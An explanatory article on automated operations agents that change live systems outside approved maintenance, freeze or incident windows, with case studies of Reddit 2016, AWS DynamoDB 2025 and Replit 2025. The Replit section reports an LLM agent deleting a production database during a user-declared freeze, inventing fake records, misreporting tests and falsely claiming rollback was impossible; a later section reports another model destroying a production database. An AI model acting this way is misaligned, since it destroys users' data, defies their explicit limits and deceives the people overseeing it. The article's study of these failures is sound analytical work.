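# Automated agents that change live infrastructure outside approved maintenance or incident windows

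## Changes, maintenance windows, freezes and operations agents

Organisations that run computer systems limit when anyone may change them. A bank or university reserves certain hours for planned work, forbids most changes in its busiest weeks, and gives its engineers wider powers during a failure. These limits developed for human engineers, who can check a calendar or call a colleague before they type a command. Software now does much of the same work. Some of it runs at a set hour, some corrects a system whenever it drifts from its settings, and some uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to read about a problem and choose a fix. All of it can change a live system at a time or in a place that nobody approved.

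### Reading a system and changing it

A live system, or a system "in production", is one that users depend on now, not a copy that developers keep for tests. The usual definition of a change to such a system comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says a change adds, modifies or removes "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services". This covers a new release of a web shop, one edited line in a firewall and the deletion of an old disk. A newer edition of ITIL has been available since February 2026, according to Good e-Learning's *ITIL 4 vs ITIL (Version 5)*. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial guide to that edition, keeps the same wording.

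A mutating action is an operation that changes a live system, such as a restart, a deployment, a configuration edit or a deletion. Fetching a log or listing the servers in a cluster only reads the system. Reading has risks, since a heavy query can slow a database and a log can expose personal data, but it doesn't change the system's settings or records, and an engineer who gets a misleading answer can query again. Some mutating actions can be reversed in seconds, such as switching on a feature, but others can't be reversed at all, such as deleting a table that has no backup.

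In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of LLM agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out that updating devices in the wrong order can create unsafe intermediate states even when the final configuration is correct. They therefore treat the tools an agent can call as the trust boundary. A read-only assistant may be suitable where risk is moderate, but an agent with write access needs permissions limited to its task, staged deployment, and checks it does not control.

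Every mutating action also takes effect at some moment, when it alters the live system and nobody can simply withhold it. This may be well after the command. A job can wait in a queue for ten minutes, and a deployment can work through a thousand servers in batches over an afternoon.

### Windows, freezes and incidents

A maintenance window is a stated period in which specified changes to specified systems are allowed. The University of Texas at Austin's change-management guidelines list software patches and hardware upgrades as typical work for a window, and note that users can anticipate disruption when the window is regular. Missouri S&T's *Change management* page puts the university's main network window between 10 p.m. on Monday and 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The server window is on Thursday night and the application window is from 5 to 7 p.m. on Tuesday, so an hour that is open for one group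 of systems is closed for another.

A maintenance window may also be limited to certain kinds of work. The University of Missouri System's *Change Management Policy* (2010) allows major changes on Saturday evening and Sunday morning, but reserves 2 to 4 p.m. on weekdays for routine batch programs in PeopleSoft, a suite of business software. An engineer who replaced a PeopleSoft server at 3 p.m. on a Wednesday would be working outside the approved window for that change, even though the batch window was open.

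A change freeze is a stated period in which changes are forbidden except through a defined exception. A web shop might freeze its site from mid-November to the new year and allow only repairs to serious security holes. In IT Brew's *How to pull off a successful holiday change freeze*, Maxime Petazzoni, an engineering head at Traversal, says the exception is generally a critical security finding that the company has promised its customers to fix within a set time. Universities freeze changes around the start and end of semesters. At Missouri S&T, the chief information officer can approve a crucial change during a freeze, and Texas A&M University's *Change Management* requires a higher level of approval for every change made during one.

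Maintenance windows and freezes have opposite defaults. According to *Configure schedules for Simplified Change Management* (2026), ServiceNow, where many organisations keep their change records, allows no changes outside a maintenance window and blocks changes during a "blackout", its word for a freeze. An empty calendar therefore means that changes are not allowed if the organisation uses windows, but that they are allowed if it uses only freezes. An agent that finds no entry for tonight cannot tell whether it may make a change until it knows which of these the organisation uses.

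An incident window is the period between the declaration and closure of an incident, when responders may have extra authority to make changes. Suppose a shop's payment page fails and the on-call engineer declares an incident at 19:05. Her team can then restart servers without waiting for the weekly approval meeting, until the person in charge closes the incident at 20:10.

During an incident, responders can change the system more freely than usual, while everyone else faces tighter limits. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, says the operations team "should be the only group modifying the system during an incident". PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a training guide from a company that sells on-call software, says even the commander should not work on the system directly and should delegate all repairs. Under these rules, a scheduled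 job unrelated to the response has less justification for changing the system during an incident than at other times.

The end of an incident window is easier to miss than its start. Google's *Incident Response* advises teams to "declare incidents early and often", so these windows open frequently. Training slides by Anx (2021), which place the incident commander above the chief executive during a response, also tell teams to declare explicitly when the response has ended. If nobody does, the extra authority has no clear end. Both sources are guidance on how a response should run, and they don't show how reliably teams close their incidents.

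### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three types by how much approval each needs. A standard change, such as renewing a website's security certificate every few months, is routine, low-risk and approved in advance. The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* lets staff propose a change as standard once it has succeeded three times in a row.

A normal change, such as upgrading a company's customer database to a new version, goes through assessment, approval and scheduling each time. Under ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022), the requester must supply details including a test plan, a backout plan, and planned start and end times. The owner of the affected service reviews the content, and then a change advisory board, a committee that checks the whole schedule for conflicts, approves the change. The change then waits in a "Scheduled"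 state until its planned start, so work approved on Thursday for Sunday may not begin on Friday.

An emergency change follows a shortened approval process because waiting would cause more harm. For example, a hospital may have to replace a failing disk in its records server tonight, before the change board meets next week. The University of Texas at Austin reserves the category for changes that end an outage or prevent an imminent one and that cannot wait longer than 48 hours. Texas A&M University adds that a failure to plan does not make a change an emergency. Emergency changes can happen outside ordinary maintenance windows. The University of Missouri System's *Change Enablement Process* provides for a separate board of senior staff to advise on them. Emergency changes also do not require a declared incident, since the hospital's disk may still be working when an engineer replaces it.

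In an emergency, the paperwork may be completed after the work. UNT System's *Change Enablement*, the standard of a group of Texas universities, calls for one approval from an emergency board and gives the change manager up to 24 business hours after the work to obtain and document it. ServiceNow's process guide allows a "retroactive" change, whose planned dates have already passed, and recommends a later review to check that people are not misusing this option.

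Most automated changes are handled as standard changes, which are approved in advance. The University of Texas at Austin requires automated changes to go through its full process unless they meet the criteria for standard changes, so a script that runs every night will usually rely on an approval given months ago. At Texas A&M University, a standard change must go through the normal change process during a freeze unless someone has marked it as eligible for freezes. The script will still run during a freeze unless someone has connected it to the freeze calendar or switches it off.

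### Three kinds of automation

An operations agent is software that repeatedly observes a system, decides what operational action to take, and carries it out.

In the notation of Bilal and colleagues, $x_t$ is the true state of the system at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The next state is drawn from the distribution $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$, so it depends on the current state, the action and chance. The agent's tools return an observation $o_t$, drawn from $O(o_t \mid x_t)$, which may be noisy or incomplete. An agent with authority level $k$ must choose its action from the set $\mathcal{A}_k$. This set consists of tools that read, tools that write, and "gates", which are checks such as approvals and policy rules that a write must pass.

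The agent sees $o_t$, a tool's report on the system, rather than the state $x_t$ itself. The system may have changed since the tool answered. The tool lists also don't specify when a tool may be used. An agent either has a tool that can restart a database or doesn't, so a gate has to check whether it may restart the database *now*. Without a gate that checks the calendar, the agent can do the same things at noon on the busiest day of the year as at 3 a.m. on a quiet Sunday.

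Programs differ in how much of this loop they leave to people. With a fixed script, a person chooses both the action and the time beforehand. A reviewer who reads "Every Sunday at 02:00, delete log files older than thirty days" knows in advance everything the script will do. Such a script decides almost nothing, but its weakness is that the time may have been chosen years ago.

A reconciliation loop repeatedly compares a system with its declared state and removes any difference. People choose the declared state, and the program works out how to reach it. *Controllers*, in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, compares such a program to a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature, and the device turns the heating on and off for as long as it has power. If the declared state specifies five copies of a program and one crashes, the loop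 starts another. The documentation describes these loops as non-terminating and says a cluster of machines may never reach a stable state. Because the loop acts whenever it finds a difference, it makes corrections during a freeze just as it would at any other time.

When an agent is built on a language model, the model chooses the action, and often its timing, while the agent runs. People supply a goal, a set of tools and some instructions. Bilal and colleagues describe an on-call agent responding to a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, queries logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off a new feature. The remedy should then go through policy checks and a trial on a small share of traffic. No one can review the action before the agent runs, because the agent chooses it only after reading the evidence. Some of that evidence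 can be out of date, such as runbooks (written procedures for operators) that describe last year's system.

There is less published research on operations agents that make changes than on those that only read data or diagnose faults. A survey of literature up to 28 August 2026 found thirteen LLM systems that researchers or companies had evaluated on operational work. One was a read-only assistant, seven diagnosed faults, and five could propose changes or execute them within limits. None of the evaluations covered the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. The survey acknowledges that companies also run agents described only in product documents or not at all, so these counts are weak evidence of how many agents have write access in practice.

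### A working test

All these rules reduce to one test, which applies equally to a person, a script and an LLM agent:

> A change is inside its window if, when it takes effect, the window is open, covers that target and that kind of action, and is still approved.

A freeze closes every window it overlaps, except to changes that have an exception. Incident windows and emergency approvals also count as windows, each with its own targets, permitted actions and end time.

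The test uses the time when a change takes effect because earlier times can give the wrong answer. An agent may check the calendar at 02:58, find the window open until 03:00, and send a command that reaches the database at 03:04. Stale authority is permission that was valid at the check but is no longer valid when the change takes effect. Change records do not always show afterwards whether a change took effect inside the window. In the process ServiceNow describes, the official start time is when the implementer moves the record to its next state, and staff can overwrite it by hand.

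The last clause of the test is hard to apply to retroactive changes, which have no approval of their own when they take effect. They pass if the organisation had already authorised the responder to act first and file the paperwork later, because that rule is then the approval. Without such a rule, approval on Monday may well excuse a change made on Saturday, but it does not put that change inside a window.

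An invented example shows how a scheduled change can go wrong. An online bookseller plans to migrate its orders database by moving the records into a new table layout. On Thursday, the service owner approves only the migration of the production orders database, for Sunday between 01:00 and 03:00. An operations agent will run it.

On Saturday a literary prize triples the shop's traffic, and management declares a freeze until Tuesday, but nobody withdraws the migration request. At 01:00 on Sunday the agent finds an approved request and a matching slot, and starts the migration during the freeze. Thursday's approval did not exempt the migration from a freeze, and a check on Friday, before the freeze was declared, would have found no problem.

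Suppose instead that there is no freeze and the agent begins on time, but the copying takes longer than planned. The earlier steps happen inside the window, but the last one, which points the shop at the new table, takes effect at 03:25, after the window closed at 03:00. Stopping at 03:00 would also have been risky, because a half-migrated database can be worse than either the old layout or the new one. A sensible plan leaves time to back out before the window closes, or names someone who can extend the window.

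In another version, the agent finishes early, notices that the marketing department's database holds a copy of the same table, and migrates that copy too at 01:50. The time and type of work match the approved change, but no one opened a window for that system. A check of the time alone would allow the migration.

The remaining failure begins the following Wednesday, when the orders database becomes very slow. The team declares an incident at 14:00 and authorises the agent to restart that database and reverse recent changes to it. Restarting the payments database at 14:40 would exceed this authority, which covers only the orders database. The agent would also misuse it by reversing the migration at 15:30 if the team had closed the incident at 15:10. The late reversal is possible because the agent's permission stays active after the incident closes. Permission that lasts until someone removes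 it is called standing access, and it usually goes unnoticed.

Only the Saturday case involves a freeze. The marketing database case is a failure of scope, and even a strictly enforced freeze calendar would not have prevented it.

A change that passes the test can still be unsafe. On Sunday, the migration could have run on the right database, at the right hour and with a valid approval, and still have locked the orders table at 01:10 and stopped the shop from selling books for forty minutes. The University of Texas at Austin lists causing an incident and running outside the window or past its end as separate grounds for calling a change unsuccessful. The unapproved migration on the marketing database was outside its window even if it drew no complaints. A window puts the disruption at an hour when fewer customers are awake and, if the planning was good, an engineer is awake. Whether such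 limits also reduce the number of failures is an empirical question.

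## Reddit in 2016 and DynamoDB in 2025: automation that acted at the wrong moment

On 11 August 2016 the discussion site Reddit went offline for about an hour and a half because its own software had shut down servers that were working normally. On the night of 19 October 2025 a program at AWS deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. Both companies relied on conventional controllers that followed fixed rules, and no language model was involved in either failure.

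At Reddit, engineers paused one program and another program undid the pause. At AWS, a plan for DynamoDB's addresses became outdated while a slow program was still waiting to apply it. Neither failure violated a scheduled change freeze.

### The migration at Reddit

Reddit has about half as much traffic at night as during the day. To save money, it ran an autoscaler, a program that rents more servers from AWS when demand rises and gives them up when demand falls. Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure development team, explained in the 2017 talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* how the autoscaler identified failed servers. A small reporting program on each server registered that server in ZooKeeper, a shared store that programs use to coordinate. The autoscaler treated any server without an entry there as failed and had AWS terminate it.

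The autoscaler also managed Reddit's cache servers, which keep copies of frequently read data in memory. It replaced any that failed but never changed the number of servers.

In 2016 Reddit was moving the whole site from an older Amazon network to a newer one, and the ZooKeeper cluster was the last part to go. The slides for the talk, Williams (2017), in *Reddit’s Architecture*, set out the plan:

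1. Launch a new ZooKeeper cluster in the new network.
2. Stop the autoscaler.
3. Point the reporting program on every server at the new cluster.
4. Point the autoscaler at the new cluster.
5. Restart the autoscaler.

The sixth step on the slide reads "Nobody knows anything happened."

The engineers were about a third of the way through step 3 when Puppet, a configuration management tool, made its half-hourly run. Puppet is in effect a reconciliation loop on a timer, so it restarted the stopped autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, which no longer had entries for the servers already moved, and it terminated about a third of Reddit's servers. That share matches the progress of the migration, which is consistent with the autoscaler removing exactly the servers that had moved.

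Reddit's infrastructure lead posted an explanation on the site a few days later. The terminations took 16 seconds, according to a passage from that post quoted in the summary *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*. Nobody could have noticed the restart and stopped it in that time.

Launching new application servers was easy, but the replacement cache servers started empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the databases, which could not handle the load, so the engineers had to refill the caches gradually. According to the summary, the site was down for an hour and a half and slow for another hour and a half. The Register (2016) also reported that the site was back to normal three hours after the outage began, but it incorrectly said that Reddit had switched off ZooKeeper. Reddit had switched off the autoscaler; a stopped ZooKeeper would not have terminated anything when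 it came back.

### Why the pause did not hold

Stopping the autoscaler changed the state of one machine, but the declared configuration still required the autoscaler to be running. Puppet was designed to correct such mismatches. A crash, a mistyped command and a deliberate pause all produce the same mismatch, a service that should be running and isn't. On most nights an engineer would want Puppet to restart a stopped autoscaler without waking anyone.

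The pause therefore ended at a time nobody had chosen. If Puppet runs every 30 minutes and an engineer stops the autoscaler $s$ minutes after the last run, the pause lasts $30 - s$ minutes, or 15 on average if the engineer ignores Puppet's schedule. A ten-minute job started at a random time would finish before the next run two times in three, but a job of 30 minutes or more never would. A five-minute rehearsal would usually have been misleading too, because the autoscaler would have stayed stopped throughout.

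The restart did damage because the autoscaler treated any server with a missing entry as failed. During the migration, a missing entry could also mean that the server had registered in the other cluster. Pointing the autoscaler at the new cluster first would not have helped, because the servers still waiting to move would have appeared dead. The plan therefore depended entirely on the autoscaler staying off during the migration.

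Facebook's 2010 outage involved the same weakness in a repair rule, although nobody had paused anything. An automated system replaced invalid configuration values in a cache with values from a permanent store. This worked as long as only the cache was wrong. When a value in the store was also invalid, the repairs did more harm than the original fault, and the site was down or unreachable for many users for about two and a half hours. A repair loop needs a correct reference, which Reddit's autoscaler lacked because it was comparing its servers with a register that the engineers were in the middle of abandoning.

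Operators who pause one controller also have to keep every other controller from undoing the pause. Reddit's engineers could have listed the autoscaler as stopped in the declared configuration, and Puppet would then have enforced the pause. They could also have stopped Puppet on the autoscaler's machine, provided that nothing else would restart Puppet and that somebody remembered to turn it back on. Many deployment tools that continuously enforce a declared configuration now let operators pause synchronisation for this purpose.

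Williams suggested a third method, adding a command at the top of the autoscaler's script to make it exit at once. If Puppet managed only whether the service was running, it could then have kept starting the autoscaler without effect. But it would have removed the added line as an unauthorised change if it also managed the script's contents.

The terminations fail the approval part of the working test. The autoscaler normally had permission to remove failed servers at any hour, but the engineers had withdrawn it for the duration of the migration. They had not recorded the withdrawal anywhere that Puppet or the autoscaler would read it. They had only stopped the autoscaler process, so starting it again was enough to undo the withdrawal.

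### What Reddit changed

By the time of the talk in November 2017, Reddit was building a new autoscaler that limits how many servers it can act on at once. If a site with 1,000 servers capped terminations at 50, the same mistake would remove 50 servers instead of more than 300, and the site would probably stay up. The drawback is that when a large part of a data centre really does fail, the autoscaler will stop at the cap and leave the rest to a person. Reddit accepted that drawback, which seems right for a program that can remove a third of a site in 16 seconds.

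The old autoscaler checked only whether a machine had registered. The new one also checks whether the service on the machine is working, using Reddit's service discovery system, the directory that Reddit's programs use to find each other. Williams also concluded that complex procedures need a checklist that colleagues have reviewed, and that the same tool should not manage both servers that hold data, such as caches, and servers that AWS can replace in a minute.

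None of this prevents Puppet from restarting a paused program. The cap limits the damage after a pause fails, and the checklist helps only if a reviewer remembers that Puppet manages the autoscaler. Two months before Reddit's outage, Parse.ly, a web analytics company, lost its real-time data service in a similar way. A regular run of Chef, a tool much like Puppet, restarted two of the three machines in a ZooKeeper cluster at the same moment. The cluster needed two working machines to answer requests, so either restart alone would have been harmless, but together they stopped it from answering.

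### How AWS kept DynamoDB's addresses current

DynamoDB's failure began in DNS, the system that translates the names of internet services into numeric addresses. When a program looks up DynamoDB's name, DNS must return the address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS constantly adds capacity, works around faulty hardware and shifts traffic between them. Updating the DNS records by hand to match would be impractical, so software does it.

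AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes two components. The planner monitors the load balancers and periodically produces a plan, which lists the load balancers for each of DynamoDB's endpoint names and the share of traffic each should get. The enactors apply the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS ran three enactors, each in a separate group of data centres and all doing the same work, so that updates would continue if one failed.

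An enactor followed this procedure:

1. Pick up the latest plan.
2. Check once that this plan is newer than the last one applied.
3. Go through the endpoints and apply the plan to each, retrying if another enactor is busy with the same endpoint.
4. Delete plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail in a talk at an AWS conference in December 2025. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of the talk. For each new plan, an enactor built a complete new set of DNS records beside the old one, then pointed the single record at the top, which customers use, to the new set. AWS kept recent sets so that an operator could switch back quickly, and deleted very old ones because Route 53 might otherwise have run out of room for records.

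Each endpoint also had a lock, which an enactor had to hold before writing. An enactor that couldn't get the lock waited and tried again. Normally this happened to the three enactors about equally often, but on 19 October it happened to one of them several times in a row. While that enactor waited, the planner kept producing plans.

### Two enactors on one endpoint

The table follows the delayed enactor and a faster one. The illustrative plan numbers come from Howard's talk, where he said he had made them up.

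| Order | Slow enactor, holding plan 110 | Fast enactor, holding plan 145 | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that 110 is newer than the last plan applied. It is. | Has not yet picked up plan 145 | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Works through the endpoints, waits and retries | Checks that 145 is newer, then applies it to every endpoint | 145 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies 110, with no second check | Starts its clean-up of plans much older than 145 | 110 |
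| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 as far too old | None |
| 5 | Cannot apply any further plan | Cannot apply any further plan | None |

AWS puts the start of the failure at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when the main endpoint's record became empty. As Howard described it, a computer that asked for DynamoDB's address got a reply containing neither an error nor an address. His version has three enactors in the race, with one finishing plan 145, another installing 146 and the third holding the old plan. AWS's written summary describes only two, but the sequence that causes the damage is the same in both accounts.

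An old plan alone would not have caused an outage. The designers had expected that an enactor might sometimes install a slightly older plan over a newer one, and the next update would soon have corrected that. They had not expected an enactor to install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it at once. The clean-up deleted plans much older than the one just applied, which was safe as long as the endpoint only moved to newer plans, because plans that old were no longer in use. After the slow enactor moved the endpoint back to plan 110, that plan was in use but old enough to be deleted.

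The enactors keep looking for new plans to install, so one of them might soon have repaired the deletion if the rollback record had not prevented it. AWS had added this record for quick recovery, and with every update an enactor had to point it to the plan most recently in use. That plan was now missing, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. The rollback record and the new plan were part of one transaction, so when the record failed, Route 53 rejected both.

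### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the result of the check. This definition comes from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, as reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *CWE-367*.

Let $p$ be the number of the plan an enactor holds and $c(t)$ the number of the plan in use at time $t$. The enactor should write only if

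$$p > c(t_{\text{use}}),$$

where $t_{\text{use}}$ is the moment of writing. What it tested was $p > c(t_{\text{check}})$, at the start of its work. The two conditions agree as long as no newer plan arrives between the check and the write. For the slow enactor, plan 110 was newer than the plan in use when it checked. When it wrote, the plan in use was 145. The check had given a correct answer, and the enactor used that answer after it had expired.

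A shorter gap makes this less likely but not impossible. It also makes the fault hard to find, because the check is almost always right. Howard said that engineers might run an ordinary test of this code a million times without hitting the sequence of events that causes the failure.

According to Howard, every update began by deleting and recreating the lock record, and Route 53 rejected the whole update if the lock was no longer as the enactor expected. The slow enactor therefore had to hold the lock when it wrote, but it could still write an outdated plan because it had checked whether the plan was outdated only at the start.

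Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt the fault from AWS's published description. A model checker tries every possible order of events in a simplified system to find one that breaks a stated rule. Younas modelled one planner and two enactors, with the rule that nothing may delete the active plan. The checker found a violation in which the fast enactor applies plan 4, the slow one then applies plan 3, and the fast one's clean-up deletes plan 3.

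*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) translated that model into another modelling language. Its first attempt treated everything an enactor does as one atomic action, which no other program can interrupt, and no race appeared. The race appeared only after the model split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both models rely on assumptions about AWS's code, which the modellers had not seen. They show that the sequence AWS described is enough to cause the failure, but they can't confirm the details of the code.

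The obvious repair is to make the steps atomic, as Younas's corrected model does. In the real system, that would have required holding locks on many endpoints at once. According to the TLA+ post, AWS presumably split the work for speed. Howard said instead that the team wanted to keep the system simple, and that locks spanning several endpoints are complicated. The team didn't much care how fast the enactors worked, Howard said, because any one of them could do the job. Another repair is to keep the steps separate but repeat the freshness check as part of the write.

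A permission can go out of date between check and use, just as a plan can. Designs that recheck authority when a change takes effect are meant to prevent this. But the enactor's permission was still valid on 19 October. AWS allowed it to change DNS records at any hour, and no freeze or window applied, so checking the calendar immediately before the write would not have stopped plan 110.

AWS's engineers built their own formal model after the outage and found that the original design had been correct. Later software changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, points out that a model made at design time would therefore not have caught it. The blog also notes that every mechanism involved was meant to improve reliability, including the spare enactors, the locks, the clean-up and the rollback record.

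### Recovery by hand

The engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source at 12:38 a.m., fifty minutes after the failure began. Howard said hundreds of alarms had gone off in his team alone. The one that pointed directly to the cause took fifteen minutes to find. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable numbers, which made it harder for tired people to tell which was newer. Many of the recovery tools also depended on a working enactor, and the enactors had broken.

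Temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired important tools by 1:15 a.m. Engineers restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next fifteen minutes as their computers discarded the empty DNS answer they had stored.

The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. During the repairs, AWS had a problem similar to Reddit's. New servers were entering service before they had received their network settings, so health checks on some load balancers failed even though the servers were healthy. The automation removed those load balancers from DNS, returned them when the next check passed, and then removed them again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover that was removing capacity, and connection errors fell. The failover stayed off until they switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

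AWS also disabled the planner and enactors in every region, because the engineers did not yet understand the race but knew it could occur anywhere. Howard said they finished at 5:38 a.m. Pacific time, and that the team had known beforehand that it could freeze DNS in its current state. AWS could not easily add capacity to DynamoDB in the meantime, but the team could accept this because it plans capacity weeks or months ahead. AWS had a validated fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by the 24th and had it running everywhere by the 28th.

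AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which is essentially Reddit's cap on terminations. It also promised to fix the race condition in DynamoDB's automation and add protections against incorrect plans before turning that automation back on.

Howard also raised the possibility of sending routine changes down a slow path that takes hours and keeping a fast one for emergencies, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of data centres. Most of the planner's plans came from added capacity and routine traffic shifts, none of them urgent, and he said that with fewer plans the race would never have come to light. But with two paths, engineers would rarely use the fast one and might discover during an emergency that it no longer worked. Using a single path for everything tests it every day. Howard did not say which arrangement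 AWS would choose.

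## Replit in 2025: a freeze given only as an instruction

In July 2025, an agent built on a language model deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a company that runs events and an online community for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent that a freeze was in force and that it must show him every change before making it. The deletion violated both instructions. Lemkin could give these instructions only by typing them into the same chat he used to ask the agent to build his software.

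### The order of events

The agent belonged to Replit, a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) covers Lemkin's posts starting on 12 July, when he reported building a prototype in a few hours. He liked that Replit tested the program and published it from the same workspace. By 17 July he had been charged $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan, and he was still enthusiastic.

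The agent was fabricating data before it deleted any. Gizmodo reports that by the fourth day it had begun to overwrite the program without being asked, produce false reports and add invented people to the database. On 18 July, according to The Register, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the whole day using fake data to hide faults and had misreported the result of a test. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people, which are separate from the real records that the agent deleted.

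Lemkin announced the deletion in a post on X dated 18 July, which SFist (2025) reproduces. Tom's Hardware places the discovery on "Day 9" of the experiment, but Lemkin headed his 17 July post "Day 7", which would make 18 July Day 8. The dated announcement is the better guide. Another of his posts mentions a deletion "between my last session and now", which suggests that he found the loss when he returned to the project.

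SaaStr's own account gives 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) gives more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, probably the same figures rounded. Fortune also uses Lemkin's name for the restriction, a "code and action freeze", so the freeze covered commands as well as code edits.

Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. The agent answered that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked when he tried it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he still lost about 100 hours of work, though SaaStr gives more than 100 hours as the time he had spent building before the deletion.

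The agent broke a freeze again on 20 July. Lemkin said this happened in his first exchange with the agent that day, seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in a tool like Replit. He also found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program, without deleting a database.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots of the agent's replies. The deletion itself is better supported, because Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. Replit had no obvious reason to admit this if it had not happened.

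It is less certain how often Lemkin repeated the freeze. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about unauthorised changes during freezes. The Register quotes him on the same eleven warnings directly after describing the fictional people, which suggests he was forbidding the fake data. Either way, the agent repeatedly did something its user had told it not to do, but the figure is weak evidence that it ignored the freeze eleven times.

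### Why the rollback worked

Replit's documentation had already described the rollback feature that the agent said was missing. The Stack quotes a guide for new users saying that a rollback reverts "any database changes" along with the program and the conversation. *Replit App History*, published by Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, had announced the feature as a way to return to earlier versions of both code and data.

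The guide also says that a rollback affects the whole development environment, the private copy in which a user builds and tests. The rollback restored SaaStr's live records, presumably because development and production shared a database, which would also have exposed those records to the agent.

Masad said the agent gave the false answer because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. This is plausible, because restoring a program's code does not restore its database on many other systems, and a model without Replit's documentation could easily give a confident but wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune that he had relied on the agent's answer and would now challenge it. A user in his position could have lost the data permanently by believing the agent and building a new database over the old one.

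### Where the freeze was kept

A language model works from its context, the text it receives each time it produces a reply. For an agent such as Replit's, the cycle is roughly this:

1. The platform assembles the context from its own instructions, the conversation, parts of the program and the results of earlier commands.
2. The model produces text, which may include a command.
3. The platform runs the command, using the project's credentials.
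4. The result goes into the context, and the cycle repeats.

Lemkin's freeze entered at step 1 and could influence only step 2. At step 3, the database checks whether the connection sending a command has permission to delete tables. The agent's connection had that permission before the freeze and kept it throughout. In the notation of Bilal and colleagues, the freeze removed nothing from $\mathcal{A}_k$, the set of actions available to the agent, and added no gate.

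At Reddit, the configuration that Puppet read did not include the engineers' decision to pause the autoscaler. At Replit, the agent did receive Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes, but the freeze was not set in the database, which could have blocked the command even if the agent got everything else wrong.

Freezes for human engineers often work the same way. A company emails its staff that nobody may deploy until January but leaves their access unchanged. This can work tolerably well because an engineer who forgets the email may still be reminded by holiday decorations in the office or by a colleague who asks what she is doing. An agent has only its context and whatever it chooses to look up.

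### What must go right for such a freeze to hold

Suppose the agent reaches a point where a forbidden command would help it finish its task. The freeze will stop it only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The instruction is still in the context.
- The agent recognises that the command falls under it.
- The agent knows that the freeze is still in force.
- The agent ranks the freeze above finishing the task.

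Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the probabilities of these conditions, each one given that the conditions before it hold. If $n$ such occasions arise, independently of each other, the freeze survives them all with probability

$$P = (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^n.$$

With every $p$ at 0.99, the freeze holds about 96% of the time on a single occasion, but only about 45% of the time over twenty. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from any agent, and real occasions are not independent, because an instruction that has dropped out of the context is usually missing on every later occasion too. But the formula shows why an agent can respect a freeze all afternoon and break it in the evening, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

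A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a 100-hour project produces far more than that. Platforms therefore compress older material, often by having a model summarise it. A good summary would keep a freeze word for word, but a poor one might turn "make no changes until I say so" into "the user is worried about stability", which doesn't forbid changes. Replit (2026) notes in a changelog that its agent used to stop work for more than 30 seconds to optimise its memory and now does this in the background. This saves waiting time but removes a visible sign that the agent's context has just been rewritten, which might have prompted a careful user to repeat the freeze.

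It is hard to tell whether the agent had lost Lemkin's instruction in this way. Screenshots described by SFist show the agent citing a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", so it apparently had that wording when it apologised. It may not have had it when it ran the command, because Lemkin's complaint could have prompted the platform to fetch older messages or a stored file of instructions. The violation on 20 July came in the first exchange of the day, and the outcome would look the same whether the agent ignored the previous day's freeze or started without access to it.

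Lemkin's "code and action freeze" clearly covered deleting a database. It was harder for the agent to recognise that the database was live, because it was working in a development session, where creating and deleting tables is routine. Even Lemkin had not known that the preview and public versions of his program shared one database. An agent that mistook the tables for test data could have treated deleting them as ordinary cleanup.

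A similar confusion reportedly caused another loss a year later. Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups recovered only part of the data. The report does not describe a freeze, but an agent trying to obey a freeze on production would still break it if it made this mistake. A more capable model does not remove the problem if the two environments look alike to the agent.

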